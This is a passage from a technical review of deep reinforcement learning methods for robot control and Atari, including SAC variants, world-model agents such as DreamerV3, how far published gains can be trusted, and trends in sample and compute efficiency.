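where H_t is the entropy (randomness) of the policy at step t and α sets the size of the bonus. In the critic's target, the bonus appears as −α × log π(a′|s′), which is larger for unlikely actions.

For given action values Q, the best policy makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(Q/α). If α is 0.2 and two actions have values of 5.0 and 4.9, the agent takes the better one 62% of the time and continues to learn about the other. If the values are 5.0 and 4.0, it takes the better one 99% of the time. The agent therefore explores less where the critic's values clearly differ, whereas DDPG adds the same amount of noise everywhere.

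Small details matter a good deal in these methods. Stooke and Abbeel (2019) reimplemented DDPG, TD3 and SAC in *rlpyt*, and their first versions of TD3 and SAC scored too low. One fix was to count the value of the steps that would have followed when an episode ran out of time, but not when the robot fell over. SAC improved further with a newer version that adjusts α automatically.

### More updates and larger networks

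SAC normally makes one update per step of experience. Making more tends to fail, because the critics overfit to the little data they have and their overestimates grow. REDQ (2021) avoided this at 20 updates per step by training ten critics and computing each target from the lower estimate of two picked at random. DroQ (2021) got similar results with two critics by adding layer normalization and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training.

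CrossQ (2023) matched or beat the sample efficiency of REDQ and DroQ on standard MuJoCo tasks without their extra updates, using only one update per step. It adds batch normalization, which rescales each layer's values using the average and spread of the current batch, and drops the target networks.

| Method | Critics | Updates per step | Critic updates per step, counting each critic |
|---|---|---|---|
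| SAC | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| REDQ | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| DroQ | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| CrossQ | 2 | 1 | 2 |

CrossQ's critics are wider than SAC's, so each update takes more computation. Its compute saving over REDQ is therefore smaller than the factor of 100 in the last column.

Larger critics also help if something keeps them stable. *WIMLE* (Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues, 2026) summarizes three such methods. BRO uses critics with 5 million weights, strong regularization and an exploration rule that favours actions that might turn out well. SimBa normalizes the inputs and uses residual blocks with layer normalization. SimbaV2 goes further by restricting the size of the features and weights.

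After a million steps on 16 Control Suite tasks, including the dog and humanoid tasks, SAC scored 0.326 out of a maximum of 1, SimBa scored 0.691, and SimbaV2 scored 0.845. SimBa is mainly SAC with a new network, so much of the gain came from the network rather than the learning rule, as with the Impala network in Atari.

### Learned models of the robot

An agent can also need less experience if it learns to predict the effects of its actions and then practises on those predictions. But errors build up. If a model has a 2% chance of going badly wrong at each step, a prediction five steps ahead is sound 90% of the time, but one 50 steps ahead only 36%.

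MBPO (2019) therefore predicts only a few steps ahead with a set of learned models. It starts each prediction from a real state in the replay memory and trains SAC on the results.

The TD-MPC methods use the model to plan. Before each move, they generate many sequences of H actions and estimate the return of each as

sum of γ^u × R(z_u, a_u) for u = 0 to H − 1, plus γ^H × V(z_H).

Here z_u is the hidden state that the model predicts after u actions, R is the predicted reward and V is the value function. The planner generates new action sequences near the best ones, repeats this a few times, and carries out only the first action of the resulting sequence before planning again. As in MuZero, the hidden state doesn't have to describe what the robot looks like. TD-MPC2 (2024) scored 0.696 on the 16 tasks, about the same as SimBa.

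Under this formula, one mistaken estimate at the end of a plan can make the whole plan look good. *EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by averaging the estimates obtained by stopping after one action, two actions and so on up to H. Suppose one plan has estimates of 10, 10 and 16, and another has 13, 13 and 14. The old formula favors the first plan because 16 is greater than 14, but averaging favors the second, by 13.3 to 12. The method also averages over several learned models, and avoids training the policy on plans about which the models disagree.

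EfficientTDMPC matched the final score of BMPC, an earlier method of the same family, with 57% fewer steps across 28 Control Suite tasks and the 14 HumanoidBench tasks. Its training took about as long as BMPC's.

WIMLE builds on MBPO instead. An ordinary model predicts the average outcome, which may never occur. If a foot slips either left or right, the average is that it stays put. WIMLE's model generates several possible outcomes and trains only the one closest to what happened, so the model can learn distinct outcomes instead of their average. WIMLE uses seven such models and weights each predicted step by 1/(σ + 1), where σ is the spread of their predictions. Early in training, using predictions without these weights sometimes gave worse results than using no model.

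WIMLE solved 8 of the 14 HumanoidBench tasks, compared with 5 for SimbaV2 and 4 for BRO. However, Aghabozorgi and colleagues chose the prediction length separately for each task, which takes extra experiments that are not counted in the reported steps. WIMLE and EfficientTDMPC are hard to compare because the WIMLE comparison omits BMPC and the two papers use different sets of Control Suite tasks.

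### How DreamerV3 learns

DreamerV3 also trains on predictions, but it can learn from images and works on many kinds of tasks. Its world model, described in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), processes each step of experience as follows.

1. An encoder compresses the observation into a short code, z_t.
2. A recurrent network updates a memory of what has happened so far: h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}).
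3. Another network guesses z_t from h_t alone, without the observation.
4. From h_t and z_t together, the model predicts the reward and whether the episode continues, and reconstructs the observation.

Training reduces the errors in steps 3 and 4. It also pushes the encoder slightly towards codes that are easy to predict. This push stops once the predictions are good enough, because otherwise the encoder could make its codes perfectly predictable by leaving out all information.

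Step 3 lets the model run without the environment. Starting from a remembered moment, the actor picks an action, the model guesses the next code and reward, and the cycle repeats for about 15 steps. Hafner and colleagues call this imagination. The critic learns to predict the return

R_t = r_t + γ × [(1 − λ) × V_{t+1} + λ × R_{t+1}],

where V_{t+1} is its own estimate for the next state and λ is 0.95. This mostly relies on the predicted rewards but also mixes in the critic's estimates, which stand in for everything beyond the last imagined step. The actor learns from these returns by a policy gradient. In the real environment, the actor chooses directly, without any search.

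In the 2023 control experiments, DreamerV3 replayed each real step 512 times on average. If every replayed step starts an imagined sequence of 15 steps, the actor trains on about 7,700 imagined steps for each real one.

Reconstructing observations mattered more than predicting rewards and values. Performance fell much further when Hafner and colleagues stopped the reconstruction errors from shaping the model's codes than when they stopped the reward and value errors from shaping them. Like SPR's prediction task in Atari, reconstruction helps the agent learn when rewards are rare.

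### One configuration for many tasks

DreamerV3 uses the same settings on more than 150 tasks, including robot control, Atari and 3D mazes. The main obstacle is that rewards and observations differ hugely in size. DreamerV3 compresses large numbers with the function

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1),

which turns 1 into 0.69 and 10,000 into 9.2. It also divides returns by their typical range before training the actor, but only if that range is larger than 1. Without that limit, an agent that had found almost no reward would amplify random noise.

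Some settings vary between benchmarks. In the 2023 version, the network had 12 million weights for robot control and 200 million elsewhere, and each step was replayed on average from 32 times in Atari to 1,024 times in one set of small tasks. Hafner and colleagues chose the amount of replay to suit each benchmark's budget of steps. But they didn't have to retune the learning rate or exploration for each new domain. Such tuning uses experience that published step counts usually omit.

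### Diamonds in Minecraft

The best-known test of DreamerV3 was to find a diamond in the video game Minecraft. To do so, a player has to collect wood, make a series of tools, mine iron and dig deep underground, in a world that is different every time. In each episode, the agent received one point the first time it obtained each of 12 items, ending with the diamond, plus tiny rewards and penalties for changes in health.

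All ten training runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps. At the game's 20 steps per second, this is 58 days of play, although the paper gives the figure as about 100 days. Each run took nine days on one GPU. The standard agents PPO, Rainbow and IMPALA never found a diamond in the same number of steps.

Even by the end of training, DreamerV3 got a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes, according to the 2023 paper. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to get one. The researchers also made the game easier by letting the agent break blocks in a few steps and craft items with single commands. Breaking a block normally means holding a button for up to 400 steps, which an agent choosing at random among 25 actions would do about once in 10^559 attempts.

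OpenAI's VPT, which preceded DreamerV3, used human recordings and 720 GPUs for nine days to learn to find diamonds in Minecraft. DreamerV3 used no human data and 720 times fewer GPU-days. But VPT had to craft with a mouse and break blocks at normal speed, which DreamerV3 did not, so better learning doesn't explain the whole difference.

Dreamer 4 learned to play Minecraft without practicing in the game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained a world model with 2 billion weights on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, had the agent imitate useful parts of the recordings, and then improved it through practice inside the world model. The agent used the ordinary mouse and keyboard controls and found a diamond in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long episodes. It obtained an iron pickaxe in 29% of episodes, compared with 11% for an imitation agent based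 on Google's Gemma 3 model.

The recordings amount to 106 days of play, nearly twice DreamerV3's experience, and Dreamer 4's models trained on 256 to 1,024 TPUs instead of one GPU. Dreamer 4 therefore doesn't reduce the total data or compute, but a half-trained agent never has to act in the real environment, where a robot could break something. Most of the data also doesn't need a record of the player's actions. With actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the model's predictions of their effects achieved 85% of the gain from having actions for all the hours on one measure of image accuracy, and 100% on another.

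### Steps needed for the same score

The WIMLE paper reports scores on the 16 Control Suite tasks after 100,000, 200,000, 500,000 and 1 million steps. Linear interpolation between those points gives a rough estimate of how many steps each method needed to match the final scores of SAC and SimBa.

| Method | Steps to reach 0.326 (SAC's final score) | Steps to reach 0.691 (SimBa's final score) |
|---|---|---|
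| SAC | 1 million | – |
| SimBa | 270,000 | 1 million |
| TD-MPC2 | 180,000 | 980,000 |
| SimbaV2 | 140,000 | 450,000 |
| BRO | 110,000 | 750,000 |
| WIMLE | just under 100,000 | 350,000 |

WIMLE needed a tenth of SAC's experience to reach the lower score. It makes 10 policy updates per step, so if SAC made its usual one, both needed about a million updates. WIMLE therefore saved little compute or used more than SAC, because it also has to train and run its seven models. BRO's figure in the last column is doubtful, since its score barely rose between 200,000 and 500,000 steps and then jumped from 0.542 to 0.846.

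DreamerV3 finished at 0.286, below both scores, although it matched TD-MPC2 in the *Nature* paper's tests that used joint readings as input. Those tests covered 20 tasks, none with the dog or humanoid, so a method's rank depends heavily on which robots the benchmark includes.

Ranking the methods by training time can change the order again. Hafner and colleagues measured 1.3 days of training for TD-MPC2 from joint readings and 8 days from images. Their 2023 paper lists about a tenth of a day for DreamerV3 to train on a million steps of images. The TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 figures may come from different setups, but TD-MPC2 plans before every step, which takes time.

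### Spending samples to save time

Many engineers have a fast simulator and care more about training time than the number of steps. Suppose method A needs 1 million steps but does so much training computation per step that it runs at only 50 steps a second, while method B needs 100 million steps and runs at 100,000 a second in a parallel simulator. Method A takes 5.6 hours and method B takes 17 minutes. On a single physical robot that runs at 50 steps a second, A still takes 5.6 hours, but B takes 23 days.

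In the 2023 control tests, PPO averaged about 215 points when learning from joint readings, less than a third of DreamerV3's score. But PPO learns from each step only a few times, and Hafner and colleagues found that it ran about ten times faster than DreamerV3, even with DreamerV3 at its lowest replay setting.

Simulators that run on a GPU, such as MuJoCo Playground, have made this approach much more attractive. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) uses MuJoCo Playground for its control and humanoid tasks. FastTD3 (2025) runs TD3 on large numbers of simulated robots at once, with very large batches and a critic that predicts a distribution of returns. It solved a range of HumanoidBench tasks in under three hours on one GPU. FastTD3 still reuses experience from a replay memory, as TD3 does, but its speed comes from collecting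 far more experience.

Robots that train for the same length of time can use very different amounts of experience. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes* (2021), thousands of simulated four-legged robots learned together to cross rough ground in 20 minutes. In *A Walk in the Park* (2022), one real four-legged robot learned to walk in about 20 minutes from its own experience. *Towards Bridging the Gap between Large-Scale Pretraining and Efficient Finetuning* (2026) tries to combine the two approaches for humanoid robots, using large-scale training followed by sample-efficient adaptation.

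## How far published reinforcement learning gains can be trusted

Most robot-control and Atari results come from a few training runs per task, with code and settings that each team chose for itself. Since 2017, several groups have rerun published methods more carefully and found that luck, tuning or unequal comparisons produced some of the reported gains.

### Random seeds and codebases

A training run starts from random weights and explores at random, so two runs of the same program can end with very different scores. The seed is the number that sets this randomness. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained TRPO, the policy gradient method that preceded PPO, ten times on HalfCheetah, a MuJoCo running task, changing only the seed. They averaged five of the runs into one learning curve and the other five into another. The two curves were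 far apart, and a standard test found the difference statistically significant (p = 0.0016), even though both came from the same algorithm.

There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and most of them probably give curves that are closer together than the two in the experiment. The experiment shows that an average of five runs can mislead, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

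Some papers made the problem worse by reporting only their best few runs. If five runs score 500, 1,000, 1,500, 2,000 and 2,500, their average is 1,500, but the best three average 2,000, which is a third higher without any change to the method.

Henderson and colleagues also ran different teams' code for the same algorithm with the same settings. The table gives average scores on HalfCheetah after 2 million steps, with standard errors.

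| Algorithm | Codebase | Score |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO | original code (2015) | 1,939 ± 140 |
| TRPO | rllab (2016) | 834 ± 317 |
| TRPO | OpenAI Baselines (2017) | 205 ± 256 |
| DDPG | OpenAI Baselines (2017) | 4,198 ± 606 |
| DDPG | rllabplusplus (2016) | 2,771 ± 535 |
| DDPG | rllab (2016) | 1,573 ± 385 |

A new method that scored 1,500 would beat TRPO in two of these codebases and lose to it in the third. Rankings also depend on the task. Of the four algorithms Henderson and colleagues compared, DDPG scored highest on HalfCheetah and lowest on Hopper, a one-legged robot that falls over easily.

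### Unreported details in PPO

TRPO and PPO both limit how far one update can change the policy, TRPO by explicitly capping the average change and PPO by clipping its objective. Many researchers credited the clipping for PPO's higher scores. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) documents nine other differences in OpenAI's PPO code that the PPO paper left out or barely described. For example, the code rescales rewards, normalizes observations and sometimes lowers the learning rate during training.

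They tested both algorithms with and without these details, training at least 80 agents for each score.

| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without the details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

In the usual comparison, where PPO has the implementation details and TRPO does not, PPO leads by 220 points on Humanoid. When both have them, TRPO leads by 224. On Hopper, adding the details raises PPO's score by 371 points and TRPO's by 423, while changing the algorithm makes a difference of less than 100 either way.

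In this test, Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of implementation details for TRPO on each task but took PPO's from OpenAI's code, so TRPO's lead on Humanoid may come partly from extra tuning. After a similar search, PPO without clipping did about as well on Humanoid as ordinary PPO (831 against ordinary PPO's 806), though it scored lower on the other two tasks.

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, studied such details on a much larger scale. They implemented more than 50 design choices in one program and trained over 250,000 agents on five MuJoCo tasks. Because settings can depend on each other, they varied related ones together at random. They then looked at the 95th percentile of the results, which is roughly the score a researcher could expect from the best of 20 random configurations.

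The policy's behaviour before training, a choice that papers rarely mention, had one of the largest effects on performance. Starting the policy network's last layer with much smaller weights raised performance on Humanoid by 66%. Other choices helped on some tasks and hurt on others. For example, rescaling the value function's targets was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid but significantly reduced scores on Walker2d.

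The two studies even reached conflicting conclusions about ReLU, a function applied between a network's layers that replaces negative numbers with zero. Henderson and colleagues usually got the best results with it, while Andrychowicz and colleagues found that it did worst. Henderson and colleagues changed one setting at a time, which may explain the difference.

### A baseline without neural networks

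A new method can also look better than it is because nobody has tried a simple alternative. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, used a policy that just multiplies the robot's joint readings by a table of weights. In each round, their program picks random changes δ to the table, tries adding and subtracting each one, and moves the weights in the direction

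average of [r(+δ) − r(−δ)] × δ,

where r is the total reward of an episode. If adding a change earns 120 points and subtracting it earns 100, the weights move towards that change in proportion to the difference of 20. The program also normalizes the readings and ignores the changes that did worst.

Random search reached a standard score on Hopper in about 2,000 episodes, compared with 10,000 for TRPO, and on Ant in 20,800 episodes, compared with 73,500 for TRPO. TRPO was faster on Walker2d. SAC was clearly better on HalfCheetah, scoring about 11,500 after 10 million steps, compared with 5,024 for random search.

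Mania and colleagues followed the field's custom of using three random seeds for these comparisons, then repeated the experiment with 100. The method succeeded about 70% of the time on most tasks, but only 20% of the time on Walker2d. At that rate, three runs would all succeed less than 1% of the time, yet all three original Walker2d runs had reached the target score. Mania and colleagues had chosen the settings that worked best on those three seeds, which probably explains the result better than luck does.

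Mania and colleagues also found a fault in the scoring of Humanoid. The robot earns 5 points for every step on which it hasn't fallen, so one that stands still for a full episode of 1,000 steps gets nearly 5,000. Some papers had counted 2,500 points as success, so Mania and colleagues raised the target to 6,000. They also removed the bonus during training because it taught their agents to stand still, which means their agents trained on slightly different rewards from those used by competing methods.

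### SimPLe and the Rainbow agents that matched it

The first results on the Atari 100k benchmark had a similar problem. In 2019, Kaiser and colleagues introduced SimPLe, which learns a network that predicts the next screen and reward, then trains PPO inside this simulation. It generated 15.2 million simulated decisions per game from about 100,000 real ones. The team reported that SimPLe learned from much less experience than Rainbow, which combines six improvements to DQN.

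Rainbow normally makes its first update after 20,000 decisions and then one every four decisions, so it makes only about 20,000 updates on this benchmark. SimPLe's developers tuned their copy of Rainbow but didn't publish its settings.

van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, gave Rainbow an update after every decision and let it start learning after 1,600. They also had it add up 20 steps of real rewards, instead of three, before relying on an estimate. This version, Data-Efficient Rainbow, matched SimPLe after 70,000 decisions and finished about 25% ahead. It did better in 17 of the 26 games, using 3.2 million replayed steps.

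Kielak (2020), in *Importance of Using Appropriate Baselines for Evaluation of Data-Efficiency*, went further and made eight updates per decision.

| Agent | Decisions per game | Median human-normalized score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Rainbow | 100,000 | 0.03% |
| Rainbow as tuned by SimPLe's developers | 100,000 | 2.3% |
| SimPLe | 100,000 | 10.2% |
| Kielak's Rainbow | 100,000 | 20.4% |
| Standard Rainbow | 1 million | 15.3% |

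Kielak's version did better after 100,000 decisions than standard Rainbow did after a million. Changing only the settings thus cut the experience needed more than tenfold, although the new version made over twice as many updates in total. A paper that compared a new method with standard Rainbow on this benchmark could have reported a tenfold reduction in experience that Rainbow could also achieve with different settings. Kielak's version trained in less than a day on eight processor cores, while SimPLe took over three weeks.

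Kielak found the same pattern with Episodic Backward Update, a method that replays whole games from end to start. It beat standard DQN in 20 of 25 games, but beat a DQN with four times as many updates in only 14.

Kielak concludes that most of the recent methods improved results only because they made more updates. That goes too far for SimPLe, which scored higher than Kielak's Rainbow in 13 of the 26 games and lower in the other 13. A learned model may well have helped in some games, but the experiments refute SimPLe's large overall advantage.

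### Memorized games and other differences in the rules

The original Atari console can't generate random numbers, and the standard software for running its games is deterministic, so the same actions always lead to the same result. An agent can therefore score well by memorizing a sequence of joystick moves without learning to react to the screen. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) recommends "sticky actions", which sometimes repeat the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the one it just chose.

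If a game has a 25% chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of taking the new one, a memorized sequence that changes action 20 times has only a 0.3% chance of playing out as planned. An agent that responds to the screen can correct for most of the repeats, and MEME reached human level despite them.

Machado and colleagues also list differences in experimental rules that make scores from different papers hard to compare. Some researchers ended a training episode when the agent lost a life, while others ended it only when the game was over. Some trained for a fixed number of games, which gives more experience to agents that survive longer. Researchers also tuned settings on the same games they used for the final scores, sometimes separately for each game. Machado and colleagues recommend tuning on some games and testing on the others.

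### Medians, means and intervals

Even under the same rules, which agent ranks higher can depend on how the scores are summarized. The table below gives three summaries of Kielak's scores for SimPLe and the retuned Rainbow on 26 games.

| Summary | SimPLe | Kielak's Rainbow |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 20% |
| Mean | 37% | 29% |
| Interquartile mean | 18% | 17% |

SimPLe leads on the mean largely because of Boxing and Crazy Climber, where it scored almost twice the human level. Rainbow leads on the median, which depends on only the two middle games. The agents are practically equal on the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores, here 14 games.

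*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends the interquartile mean because a few extreme games can't dominate it and it uses far more of the data than the median does. The paper applies it to all the individual runs together rather than to each game's average. Suppose an agent scores 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% in four runs of one game, and 50%, 70%, 80% and 140% in four runs of another. Dropping the two lowest and two highest of the eight scores leaves 30%, 40%, 50% and 70%, for an interquartile mean of 47.5%, compared with an ordinary mean of 55%.

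They also recommend reporting an interval, which a computer can calculate by the bootstrap.

1. For each game, draw as many runs as there were originally, at random and with repeats allowed. The first game might give 10, 30, 30 and 40, and the second 50, 70, 70 and 140.
2. Calculate the interquartile mean of these eight scores, which is (30 + 40 + 50 + 70) / 4 = 47.5% again.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

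In this example the interval runs from about 38% to 70%, so a rival agent's score of 60% would be weak evidence of progress.

To see how much this matters in practice, Agarwal and colleagues ran five Atari 100k agents 100 times each. Medians from only a few runs varied so much that they often couldn't support the published rankings. Some papers had also changed how they evaluated their agents, which made their gains over earlier work look larger. The same analysis cast doubt on some reported improvements on Procgen and the DeepMind Control Suite.

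A bootstrap can't make up for too few runs. With three runs per game, it understates the variance of an average by a third, so its confidence interval is about 18% too narrow.

### Rankings that change with experience

An agent that is best after 200 million frames may not be best after 400,000 frames. Korkmaz (2026) argues in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* that researchers working on Atari 100k overlooked this when they chose Rainbow and related methods as baselines.

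Korkmaz trained seven older agents on the benchmark for 100,000 decisions each. An agent with a dueling network had a median score of 23%, while C51, which predicts a distribution of rewards, had 9%. In the Rainbow paper, where agents trained for 200 million frames, the distributional agent had the higher median, at 164% compared with 151% for a dueling network with double Q-learning. The dueling agent's lead in Korkmaz's test also depends on using the median, since its mean score (29%) was slightly below C51's (31%).

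A theoretical result helps to explain such reversals. For a simple class of agents whose value estimates are weighted sums of d features, the total reward lost over K episodes grows roughly as

d√K + √d × I × K,

where I measures how badly the features fit the task. The first term is the cost of learning the weights, and the second is the cost of an error that no amount of training removes. Compare a small model with d = 10 and I = 0.01 to a large one with d = 40 and no error. After 10,000 episodes, the small model has lost about 1,300 points and the large one 4,000. After 4 million episodes, the losses are about 146,000 and 80,000, so the large model is now better.

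Korkmaz says that results with abundant data carry no relevant information about performance with little data. Korkmaz's theorem shows only that rankings can reverse between the two settings, and it doesn't cover neural networks. In the experiments, plain DQN had the lowest median score of the seven agents at 100,000 decisions, and it is also weak at 200 million frames.

The practical criticism is more convincing. DrQ, an agent from 2020, builds on a dueling network and trains it on altered copies of the screen images. Its developers reported a score 82% higher than Data-Efficient Rainbow's, but Korkmaz found that this score was only 11% higher than the dueling agent's without the altered images. Agarwal and colleagues measured a lower score for DrQ, which the dueling agent beat by 15%. However, Korkmaz used DrQ's settings for all seven agents, and these may suit a dueling network better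 than the others.

### Reporting in 2025 and 2026

Some recent papers follow the statistical advice. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) gives bootstrap intervals from 50,000 resamplings, though with only three runs on each of 56 Atari games. The developers of BTR and Disco57 reported interquartile means. Korkmaz's own paper instead gives medians and means with standard errors.

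Tuning and baselines show less sign of improvement. WIMLE's developers chose its prediction length separately for each robot task in 2026, nine years after Machado and colleagues warned against such tuning. Papers on Atari 100k still compare their agents with different sets of rivals. These examples are too few to show what most researchers do, but they suggest that better statistics have been easier to adopt than fairer comparisons.

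### Gains that survive better baselines

Tuning can be real progress. If a setting works on tasks that nobody used to choose it, the next user needs less experience or compute, just as with a new learning rule. The implementation details in OpenAI's PPO code raised TRPO's scores on all three tasks tested, by between 9% and 76%, although Engstrom and colleagues selected them separately for each task. DreamerV3 is stronger evidence because it uses mostly the same settings on more than 150 tasks.

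PPO's objective also performed well on new tasks. Andrychowicz and colleagues compared it with five alternatives, not including TRPO, using the best settings they found for each. PPO still did best on Ant and Humanoid, which the original PPO paper had not used. This is compatible with Engstrom and colleagues' results, since the two methods without any limit on how far the policy can move did worst on every task.

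Later agents scored far higher than the retuned baselines on Atari 100k. Kielak's Rainbow used each step of experience about 200 times and reached a median of 20%. BBF reached 92% while using each step only slightly more often, and SPR reached 42% while using each step far less, so extra updates can't explain most of the difference. EfficientZero V2, which plans with a learned model, reached 129%, so learned models were useful on this benchmark even though SimPLe's advantage didn't last.

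Gains of this size are credible as reductions in the experience an agent needs, particularly when the old agent has had as many updates as the new one. A 10% or 20% improvement based on three to five runs is not credible unless the paper reports confidence intervals and both methods were run in the same codebase. Explanations of a gain need more evidence than the gain itself. For example, PPO outperformed TRPO in the implementations people used, but clipping, PPO's best-known feature, accounted for little of the difference.

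## Whether reinforcement learning progress resembles supervised learning progress

Programs that recognise images or write text also now need less training for the same results. They learn mostly by supervised learning, in which the training data contain the right answers, such as the label of a picture or the next word of a text. Dorner concluded in 2021 that reinforcement learning was becoming more efficient at a comparable rate. But Dorner measured experience, while the studies of supervised learning measured compute. A method can use less of one and more of the other.

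### How fast agents came to need less experience

Dorner collected published training curves on popular benchmarks instead of running experiments, noted how far into training each agent first reached a chosen score, and tracked how the best result changed over time.

The number of Atari frames needed to match an early agent's median score halved every 11 months for DQN, 10 for double DQN, 15 for the dueling network, and 18 for C51. Robot-control agents that read joint positions doubled their sample efficiency every 11 months on average, with a range of 5 to 24 months depending on the task and score. Those that learned from images doubled theirs every 5 months on average, with a range of 4 to 9, but the data for them begin only in 2018.

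The number of training frames per game in the largest Atari runs doubled about every seven months. Dorner estimates that the extra frames account for about half of the rise in the best Atari scores. The published curves can't show how much of the rest came from better methods and how much from extra compute.

The doubling times are also less precise than they look. For C51's score, the record changed only once in three years. Dorner's usual fit gives a doubling time of 18 months, a fit to the record-breaking results alone gives 1.2 months, and a fit that follows the record continuously up to August 2020 gives 43 months.

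Some errors probably exaggerate progress. Atari training curves rarely reached the final scores the agents' developers reported, and DQN had the second-largest shortfall. If DQN's curve is too low, the target is too easy, and later agents seem to have improved more than they did. Dorner also couldn't retune the old agents to learn quickly. Their developers cared mostly about final scores, while many later developers aimed for sample efficiency, so the trend partly reflects a change of aim. Untuned baselines, like those that made SimPLe look better than it was, also exaggerate progress.

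### Did the trend continue?

At least one of these rates has to end soon. In Walker Walk, a simulated robot learns to walk from camera images, and the number of training steps it needed to score 400 out of 1,000 halved every 4.5 months. At that rate, the number would fall from 130,000 to one after 17 more halvings, which would take six and a half years and end in 2027. Dorner gives this extrapolation as a warning, since nobody expects a robot to learn to walk from a single training step. WIMLE, a control agent from 2026, still trains for up to a million steps.

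Compute savings also have a limit, but it is further away. Training AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, took about 5 × 10^17 operations, a number that can be halved about 59 times before it reaches one. The realistic minimum is much higher than one in both cases.

In 2021, EfficientZero came close to DQN's level on 26 Atari games with 1/500 of the frames. This means sample efficiency doubled nine times in under seven years, or once every nine months, slightly faster than Dorner's rate. However, those 26 games are easier on the whole than the full 57.

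Progress in robot control looks slower. On 16 Control Suite tasks, SAC (2018) needed a million steps to reach its final score, and WIMLE, eight years later, needed just under 100,000 to match it. Sample efficiency therefore doubled every 29 months, which is slower than any of Dorner's estimates for control from joint readings. Progress was faster at a higher score, which took TD-MPC2 (2024) 980,000 steps and WIMLE 350,000, a doubling about every 16 months. These tasks differ from Dorner's and include some robots that are much harder to control, so the results don't show that progress slowed on Dorner's own tasks.

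### Compute savings in supervised learning

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* reports how much compute newer image-recognition networks need to match AlexNet, which means having the right label among their five best guesses for 79.1% of the test pictures. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed fell 44-fold, a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. The compute needed to match the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, a later network, fell tenfold in four years, a doubling of efficiency every 17 months. Machine translation improved faster, with a 61-fold reduction in compute in three years.

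Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to 124 published image-recognition networks. They estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every nine months because of better methods, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months.

The usual figure for language models comes from a 2024 study of 231 models by Ho, Besiroglu and others. It found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with an interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months, according to Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). A simpler measurement gives a similar rate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years, which is a halving every nine months.

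| Field | Resource counted | Doubling time of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | frames | 10 to 18 months |
| Robot control from joint readings | steps | 5 to 24 months |
| Robot control from images | steps | 4 to 9 months |
| Image recognition at AlexNet's level | compute | 16 months |
| Image recognition, statistical model | compute | 9 months (4 to 25) |
| Language models, statistical model | compute | 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3) |

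The ranges overlap, but that is weak evidence of similarity. An interval as wide as 4 to 25 months would include almost every rate Dorner found, even if the two kinds of learning had nothing in common. Estimates for language models vary just as widely. Cunningham and colleagues list rates from 1.5 to 10 times a year, or doubling times from about 20 months to less than 4. The highest rate covers the whole process of building a model, including the training that follows pretraining on large amounts of text.

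Supervised results depend on tuning too. Hernandez and Brown changed the learning-rate schedule for every network except AlexNet, and this change often made the newer networks look two to four times more efficient. AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes over the training images. If its developers had stopped there, the measured efficiency gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

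### When saving experience costs compute

An agent's training compute is its number of steps of experience multiplied by the compute it uses per step. If sample efficiency doubles every 11 months for five years, the agent needs 44 times less experience. Training compute falls by the same factor only if compute per step stays constant.

| Change in compute per step | Change in experience | Change in total training compute |
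|---|---|---|
| none | 44 times less | 44 times less |
| 10 times more | 44 times less | 4.4 times less |
| 44 times more | 44 times less | none |
| 100 times more | 44 times less | 2.3 times more |

All four rows would look identical on Dorner's charts. Kielak's retuned Rainbow is a real example of the last row. It needed a tenth of the standard version's experience but made 32 times as many updates per step, so its total compute rose about threefold.

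Dorner thinks most agents increased their compute per step by much less than this, and notes that the DQN variants in the Atari comparison all used networks of the same size. The early Atari gains were probably real compute savings. Rainbow matched DQN with up to 29 times fewer frames and roughly the same compute per frame. DQN appeared in early 2015 and Rainbow in late 2017, so compute efficiency may have doubled about every seven months, faster than in image recognition.

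Developers then turned to agents that learn from very little experience, and training compute stopped falling along with the amount of experience needed. BBF, from 2023, learned from 1/500 as much experience as DQN but probably used about five times as much training compute. An agent designed to minimise compute might have continued the earlier trend, but the Atari 100k benchmark gives developers no reason to build one.

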